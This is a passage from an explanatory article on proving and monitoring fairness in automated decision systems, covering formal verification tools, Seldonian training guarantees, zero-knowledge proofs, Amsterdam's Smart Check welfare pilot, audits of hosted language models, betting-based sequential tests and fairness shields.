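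A single violating pair of applicants is enough to fail a whole network, so results for separate input ranges can be more informative. For a credit network with 24 neurons, Fairify proved that sex never changed the decision in 199 of 201 ranges and found violations in the other two, so a developer would know where to look. Fairify sometimes removes neurons that are almost always inactive, which can slightly change the model. The proof then covers only the trimmed version, so the company would have to use that version for the proof to apply.

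Newer tools also report partial results. *FairQuant* (2024) calculates the percentage of all possible inputs for which it can prove a network fair or unfair. This can differ from the percentage of applicants, because many possible inputs describe few real people or none. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) instead start from individual records. They certified 87% to 89% of the census records they tested, in less than a second each. Their "counterfactual fairness" only requires that the prediction stay the same when the protected characteristic changes, so it doesn't need the causal model that Kusner and colleagues use.

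As with paired tests, a model that never uses the protected characteristic always passes, whatever its approval rates. Biswas and Rajan also define a stricter condition that lets the two applicants differ slightly in other facts, such as by five years of age. A model that uses age and has a cutoff will usually fail this condition, as it would fail the similarity rule from Dwork and colleagues.

### Why language models are out of reach

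*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) puts the limit of exact verification methods at networks with a few thousand neurons. That figure comes from research on robustness, which tests whether small changes to one input can alter the result. Proving fairness for everyone is harder. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) explains that the verifier has to consider pairs from anywhere in the range of possible inputs, so tools that only check inputs close to a single one are not enough.

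A lender that uses 20 facts about each applicant may do well with a network small enough to verify. Language models are far larger, and even Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small models in the mortgage study, has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its formula). The condition is also hard to state for free text, because two résumés that "differ only in sex" might differ in a name, a pronoun, the mention of a women's chess club or the choice of words throughout.

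*COFT* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee for language models. It pairs each prompt with a copy that hides the protected characteristic, and uses both to limit how much that characteristic affects the choice of each word. The guarantee is statistical and assumes that new prompts resemble the ones used to set the limits. It also applies to each word separately, so it does not directly cover the final decision. If the chance of failure were 1% per word, a 200-word answer would contain two failures on average. The developers warn users not to assume that the guarantee rules out bias.

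### Proving a rate for an assumed population

Selection rates depend on who applies, so a proof about these rates needs a description of the applicants. One such description is a population model, a small program that generates random applicants with realistic characteristics.

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes an employer who offers a job to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years of experience. In the population model, college rank follows a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10 for both men and women. Experience averages 15 years for men and 10 for women, with a standard deviation of 5. The employer would make offers to 97.8% of men and 84.5% of women. The impact ratio is 0.86, so the rule passes a threshold of 0.8.

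If women averaged 8 years of experience instead of 10, the employer would make offers to 73.2% of them. The ratio would be 0.75, and the same rule would fail. The calculation is correct both times, so the employer would need data on real applicants to know which result applies.

These rates are easy to calculate by hand, but a learned model needs a more general method. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, a tool that treats each applicant as a point in space, with one dimension for each fact about them. It packs the region containing the applicants who get offers with boxes, because the probability that an applicant falls in a box is easy to calculate. Adding boxes raises the lower limit on the selection rate, and a similar calculation brings down the upper limit. The tool stops when these limits prove that the ratio between the groups'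 selection rates is above or below the threshold.

Albarghouthi and colleagues tried this on a hiring rule that ignored ethnicity but used college rank. In their population model, minority applicants tended to attend lower-ranked colleges, and FairSquare proved that the ratio was below 0.9. When they made experience count five times as much, FairSquare proved that the ratio was above 0.9. Neither proof shows which rule would hire better employees.

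The largest network in FairSquare's tests had only 37 parameters. Bastani and colleagues checked one with 16 million using VeriFair, a tool that runs the model on randomly generated cases until the chance of a wrong verdict falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of one in ten billion, this took about ten minutes. The network recognized sketches of dogs, and the two groups compared were drawings from the United States and drawings from other countries, so the test shows that VeriFair can handle large networks but not that it is useful for decisions about people. VeriFair only has to run the model, so in principle it could also test a language model, if someone could write a program that generates realistic résumés.

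A verdict can take much longer when the true ratio is close to the threshold. In the sketch test, the ratio was about 0.59. VeriFair took 84 hours to establish that the ratio was below 0.60, and it had not reached a verdict on a threshold of 0.59 after 96 hours.

The one-in-ten-billion limit covers only the chance of drawing unusual cases. Error is much more likely to come from a population model that describes the applicants badly, and more computing does not reduce that error.

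### Training that can end without a model

Verification can find unfairness but, as *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out, it does not make a model fairer. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build the check into training. They call their algorithms "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. For a lender, a simple version works like this:

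1. The lender writes a measure g that is zero or less when a model is acceptable. For example, g could be Group A's approval rate minus Group B's, minus a tolerance of 5 percentage points.
2. The lender chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of getting an unacceptable model, such as 5%.
3. The algorithm splits the lender's records into candidate data and safety data.
4. Using only the candidate data, it looks for an accurate model that seems likely to pass the test.
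5. Using only the safety data, it calculates an upper limit on g that holds with at least 95% confidence.
6. If that limit is zero or less, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

In symbols, the guarantee is:

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data and a(D) is what the algorithm returns, with "No Solution Found" counting as acceptable. The probability describes the procedure as a whole. If 100 lenders each trained a model this way with δ at 5%, we would expect no more than about five to get an unacceptable model.

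The algorithm tests its candidate on separate safety data in case the candidate only looked fair by luck. According to UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, the guarantee holds however the algorithm finds the candidate, even by guesswork, as long as it doesn't use the safety data in the search.

### How large a gap the data can rule out

The upper limit in the fifth step can come from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent values. For a random sample of n people, the chance that a group's true approval rate exceeds the observed rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). The same limit applies to the chance that the true rate is below the observed rate by t or more.

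Suppose the safety data contain 10,000 people from each group, and the candidate model approves 2 percentage points more of Group A than of Group B. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each group gives:

t = √[ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 10,000)] = 0.0136, or 1.36 points

Group A's true rate could be 1.36 points higher than observed, and Group B's could be 1.36 points lower. With 95% confidence, Group A's true lead is therefore at most 2 + 1.36 + 1.36 = 4.7 points. This is within the 5-point tolerance, so the model passes. With 1,000 people per group, this upper bound would be 10.6 points, so the algorithm would return no solution.

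This calculation limits only how far Group A can be ahead of Group B. Limiting the gap in both directions with the same overall confidence would give about 5.0 points. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* describes combining separate limits in this way, which lets users type in many different fairness formulas. However, applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference would give a tighter limit of 3.7 points.

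Ordinary audit statistics would give an even smaller limit, about 3.2 points if approval rates are near 50%. They rely on the assumption that averages follow a bell curve, which is nearly true for large samples but not guaranteed. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on such an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require a bell curve, but it does require independent records from the population the lender cares about. Records that lack outcomes for refused applicants therefore cannot support a guarantee about true positive rates.

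### Does it work, and what if there is no solution?

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records from 43,303 university students in Brazil. They used scores on nine entrance exams to predict students' grades in their first three semesters. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability.

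The researchers then predicted which students would have an average above 3.0, under five fairness criteria, including demographic parity and equalized odds. The Seldonian algorithms were the only ones tested that reliably met all five, and they lost little accuracy. Two existing methods for fair training each violated at least one criterion. These are good results for a demonstration, but they come from a single large dataset, and many employers would have far fewer records.

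An algorithm could meet the guarantee by never returning a model, as *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) acknowledges. Returning no model can also be justified, for example when there is too little data or the criteria conflict. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) notes that when the tolerance, the permitted error probability and the dataset are all very small, it may be impossible for any useful algorithm to provide the guarantee.

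Returning no model is more honest than returning one with an unsupported claim of fairness, but the employer still has applicants waiting and might rerun the algorithm until a model passes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable model, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of passing at least one. Each new attempt therefore needs new safety data, which a small employer may not have. The simple algorithm also doesn't explain why it found no solution, so the employer may not know whether to collect more records or change the criterion.

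### Proving which model made the decision

A lender could have one model certified and then use another. A commitment, which is a kind of digital sealed envelope, makes this easier to detect:

1. The lender combines its model file with a long random number and calculates a short code from the two.
2. It publishes the code before making any decisions.
3. In a later dispute, it shows the file and the random number to a court or an auditor, who recalculates the code.

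If the codes match, the file is almost certainly the one the lender committed to, because finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the model and checking their guess against the published code.

A commitment does not show that the lender used the model, and it requires the lender to reveal the file to someone. Zero-knowledge proofs can address both problems, because they let a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. In a common illustration, a person wants to convince a color-blind friend that two balls have different colors without revealing which is red. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The person then says whether the friend swapped them. Someone who was guessing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right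 20 times in a row.

A lender can keep its model secret and still prove that the model it committed to produces this decision from the applicant's income and other facts. The applicant can check that those facts are right without seeing the model. Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that organizations use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that they apply the same rules to everyone, even when the rules are secret.

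Later systems add a fairness criterion. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) combines a zero-knowledge proof with a method for certifying the fairness of simple neural networks, so the public can check the certificate while the network stays secret. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes OATH, in which a company commits to a model and a set of test data, and adjusts the model to reduce the gap between groups. The company then proves that the remaining gap on those data is no larger than a specified adjustment method would leave. Evidence chosen by the audited company can still mislead, even when every calculation is correct.

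The main drawback is computing time, since proving that a model ran correctly takes much more computation than running it. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a measure of fairness from the model's parameters and summary figures about the inputs, so the model doesn't have to be run on individual records. It took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters, about 1/170 as many as Llama-3.1-8B. A lender might need only one such proof for each version of its model, but the summary figures have to describe its applicants accurately.

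A company like SCHUFA, which withheld its formula as a trade secret, could use these methods to prove that it scored everyone with the same model and that the model met a published criterion. It would still have to give people the explanation that EU law entitles them to, because a proof that hides the formula doesn't show a refused borrower which facts lowered the score.

### When a correct proof misses the unfairness

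These proofs all depend on the criterion, data and population they use. A certificate that the hospital algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients could have been correct, even though the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. A commitment would have shown that the hospital used the certified algorithm, and a zero-knowledge proof would have let the vendor keep it secret, but neither would have revealed the underestimate.

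Developers of these tools often acknowledge the tools' limits. In a credit risk tutorial, the developers of the Seldonian Toolkit, software for building such algorithms, stress that the fairness definitions they use may not be the right ones in reality. Thomas and colleagues also state that their framework does not prevent harms the user never considered.

A regulator that accepts a fairness certificate should require it to state the criterion and tolerance, the source of the data, the population covered and the model version. Specialists can check the mathematics, but applicants and their advocates may be better able to notice that the data leave out people like them or that the recorded outcome measures the wrong thing.

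## Does a system that passed its test stay fair in use?

A fairness certificate covers one version of a model and one population, and either can change once an organization starts using the system. The best-documented case is Smart Check, which Amsterdam built to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city found bias in the model and corrected it, then saw the opposite bias when it tried the model on live applications.

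### How Smart Check worked

The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Being selected by Smart Check, Amsterdam's algorithm, was a burden because investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of cases, without bias against vulnerable groups.

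The model scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and its developers tried to avoid stand-ins for these, such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to further investigation.

Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Past investigators may have misjudged some groups more than others, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

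As its fairness criterion, the city chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would bear the same burden of unjustified investigations. The first model did not meet it:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (selection rate) | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
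| Wrongly flagged, among people the model flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation. The city's criterion is weak when these rates differ, because it divides the wrongful flags by everyone in the group rather than only by those who did not merit investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, it would have met the criterion but flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation, compared with 28% of the Dutch applicants who did not.

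### Fair in testing, biased in the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

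To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data by making some past cases count for more than others. Among non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to those who had merited investigation and more weight to those who had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The reweighted data gave the model less basis for treating facts common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

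The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. A theorem shows that the gaps cannot all be zero when base rates differ. It does not show that reducing one gap always widens another, which is what Lighthouse Reports concludes from it.

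In a pilot in the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, but Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications in parallel. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement officer would check each flag before a full investigation began.

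This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigating. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

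After the pilot stopped, applicants went back to caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, the caseworkers were biased in the same directions as the model had been in the pilot. In March 2022, a committee that included welfare recipients had asked the city to drop the project. Its objection, which testing for bias could not have resolved, was that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

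### What explains the reversal?

The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for the people who actually applied. Most of the training cases merited investigation, while most ordinary applications do not. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. But the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction, and the analysts do not claim to know why.

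The reweighting may have overcorrected if the gap it offset in past cases was larger than the gap among live applicants. That could explain the reversal by nationality, but it doesn't as easily explain the reversal by gender, because the city never tried to correct for gender.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would still appear about 16% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4% instead, the probability would be only about 3%.

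The data have limits too. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the analysts' tests itself and sent back totals. The analysts saw no sign that the figures had been altered. But the city could not reproduce how it had split the data into training and test cases, and its results for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in its published bias report. The totals also depend on investigators' judgments about which flags were wrong, so a change in those judgments would look like a change in the model.

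### Why a gap can change

Two groups' false positive rates can diverge without any change to the software. Suppose a system flags everyone with three or more registered addresses, and 20% of honest applicants in each group have that many. If a housing shortage then forces members of Group B to move more often, that share might rise to 30% in Group B, which would raise the group's false positive rate from 20% to 30%.

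Moving the threshold can also create a gap between groups. Suppose 10% of honest applicants in each group score above 0.7, but 30% in Group A and 20% in Group B score above 0.5. The false positive rates are equal at a threshold of 0.7 and 10 points apart at 0.5. A higher threshold in Amsterdam would have reduced the number of investigations, but someone would have had to measure the gaps again.

A system's decisions can also change the data collected later. If 10% of applications in each of two groups contain errors, and investigators check 200 applications from Group A and 400 from Group B, they will find about 20 errors in Group A and 40 in Group B. A developer who treats every unchecked application as correct will conclude that Group B makes twice as many errors, and the next model will flag members of Group B more often.

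Decisions can affect people's prospects as well as the records about them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a lender whose decisions affect applicants' credit scores, and found that common fairness criteria can leave a disadvantaged group worse off than having no criterion at all. The invented lender shows how. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100:

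| Loans to Group B | Group B members who repay | Group B members who default | Average change in Group B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (meets equalized odds) | 120 | 70 | −2 points |
| 60 more loans, to reach demographic parity | At most 150 | At least 100 | −5 points at best |
| Better predictions, with 80% precision | 120 | 30 | +6 points |

Under the current policy, Group A's average score rises by 10 points, so a lender that meets equalized odds widens the difference between the groups. Adding loans to reach parity widens it further. The result depends on how much a default hurts compared with how much repayment helps, and on how accurate the scores are. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness criteria help in more situations when the scores contain a natural form of measurement error. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, their analysis covers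 a single round of lending, so it does not show the effects of repeated rounds.

### When an audit of a rented model expires

Many organizations use a language model that another company runs, and that company can change the model without asking them. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how such changes affect an audit. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a startup and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. The study made 248,400 requests in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Its main measure was the advantage for founders from elite universities, which was large enough to track over time, although education is not a protected characteristic.

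Of the four models tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. Given identical prompts, it offered elite founders about €17,000 more than others in 2025 and about €13,000 more in 2026. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect clearly changed under the study's strictest test. Facchini could not tell whether the provider had replaced the model or only changed how it ran.

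The evidence on successor models is stronger. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and in its successor the gap was 33 points. But among founders who got money, the elite advantage shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only those amounts would have thought the bias was fading.

Every model favored elite founders every time, so Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models. That would help with a bias that all models share, but would be less useful for racial bias in hiring, where the direction has differed between models.

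Facchini also recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, and a version label on every response. An audit under New York City's hiring law is valid for a year. Users can't rely on providers to warn them of model changes in time. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a standard model, and in both cases that Facchini could check, a provider that had promised six months gave three. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the change in its changelog, but the responses don't show it.

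### Betting against fairness

An organization that can't predict when its system will change can check it continuously. Repeating an ordinary significance test would cause too many false alarms. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that an auditor can check after every decision. The auditor bets imaginary money that the system is unfair:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
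2. Before seeing the next two decisions, one from each group, choose what fraction of the stake to bet on Group A doing better. The choice can use only past results, and a negative fraction is a bet on Group B.
3. Multiply the stake by 1 + fraction × (A's decision − B's decision), where an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

With a fraction of 0.24, the stake rises to 1.24 if the lender approves only the applicant from Group A. It stays at 1.24 if the next two applicants get the same decision, and falls to 0.94 if the lender then approves only the applicant from Group B.

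If the true approval rates are equal, no betting strategy makes the stake grow on average. Ville's inequality then means that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 times its starting value, however long the auditor keeps watching. At the invented lender, which approves 50% of Group A and 38% of Group B, the best constant bet is 24% of the stake. The stake then typically grows by about 1.5% per pair and reaches 20 times its starting value after roughly 200 pairs. A real auditor has to learn the best fraction from the results, so reaching that level takes longer.

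The test can also detect when a system becomes unfair partway through monitoring. Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the test detected the change while staying within its false-alarm limit. It may miss a gap that soon closes. The researchers also offer a version that tests only for gaps larger than a chosen tolerance.

Other researchers have extended the method. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses betting to check whether a model's behavior has changed. An employer could use such a test to learn that its audit no longer applies. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) covers many streams of decisions at once, such as those for different jobs. A simple way to limit false alarms across 100 jobs is to raise an alarm only when one stake reaches 2,000, instead of 20.

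Continuous checking needs the same data as a one-off audit. Amsterdam's criterion made this easier because it required outcomes only for the people the model flagged. But the pilot was probably too short. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the stake would need about 2,400 pairs to reach 20, three times as many as the pilot could supply.

### Monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that follows a system's decisions and updates a fairness measure after each one. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that estimate the measure with an error margin that narrows as decisions accumulate. Each update took less than a millisecond. Running a monitor does not require knowing how the system works, so an outside body could run one if it received the data.

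In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a tool that lets users write a criterion as a short formula and warns them when the gap exceeds a limit. They tried it on the Google Play Store's content moderation in December 2025, using a public EU database. Software alone consistently handled over 90% of decisions on Italian and English content. For German, the figure often fell below 80% but approached 100% on weekends. A yearly average would have hidden that pattern, which may reflect when German-speaking moderators work. Unlike the betting test, a warning based only on the observed gap does not limit false alarms, and a few decisions early in a sequence can trigger it.

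A monitor can report past decisions exactly, but predicting future ones requires assumptions. *Algorithmic Fairness: A Runtime Perspective* (2025) proves that no monitor can forecast the long-run selection rate of a system that might change in any way. A system could refuse the first million applicants and approve everyone after that, and the first million decisions would not reveal this. The monitors that Henzinger and colleagues built assume that the chances of the next event depend only on the system's current state.

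### Shields that change decisions

A fairness shield overrides decisions to keep the gap between groups within a limit. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) place the shield between the model and the applicant. It receives each person's group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for changing that recommendation. The shield works backward from the end of a fixed period to find the changes that guarantee the gap stays within the limit, with the lowest total penalty.

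Suppose a lender must keep approval rates within 10 points of each other over 100 applicants. After 99, it has approved 25 of 49 people in Group A and 20 of 50 in Group B, and the model recommends approving the last applicant, who belongs to Group A. That would make the rates 52% and 40%, so the shield blocks the loan. The applicant would have got the loan if they had applied a day earlier, or if the lender had approved one more person in Group B.

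In simulations on four datasets, with limits between 5 and 20 points, models without a shield exceeded the limit on selection rates in 44% of cases and the limit on true positive rates in 65%, while models with a shield never exceeded either. But the periods covered only 100 and 75 decisions, so many of the violations may have been due to chance. If a lender's true approval rate is 50% for both groups, the observed rates for 50 people from each will differ by more than 5 points about 60% of the time. A shield changes decisions to correct these chance differences as well as real bias.

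With a limit of 10 points, these shields reduced accuracy by less than 9 percentage points when they equalized selection rates. When they equalized true positive rates, the loss ranged from about 2 to 60 points, depending on the dataset and the model. Equalizing true positive rates also requires someone to find out the true outcomes while the system is still making decisions.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, describe a gentler shield that overrules decisions at random, and does so more often as the past record becomes more lopsided. Suppose a website should show two companies' ads equally often. One such shield would overrule 4% of the choices that favor the leading company when that company has 60% of the ads shown so far, and 16% when it has 70%. The company's share stays within a chosen range with high probability and settles at the target in the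 long run, although these guarantees are weaker if the underlying system changes.

A random change is still hard to justify to the person it harms, because the shield gives them a worse result based on decisions about other people rather than anything in their own application. In the United States, an employer that used a shield would also risk a disparate treatment claim, since the shield takes the applicant's group into account. Cano and colleagues suggest that where experts make the final decision, a shield could adjust only the recommendation they see. The experts could then reject the recommendation, but they would need to know that the shield had changed it.

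Shields are easier to defend for advertising than for welfare investigations. If Smart Check had flagged too many women, a shield could have narrowed the gap by sending more men to investigators, including men who had done nothing wrong. An alarm would instead have given the city a reason to pause and look for the cause.
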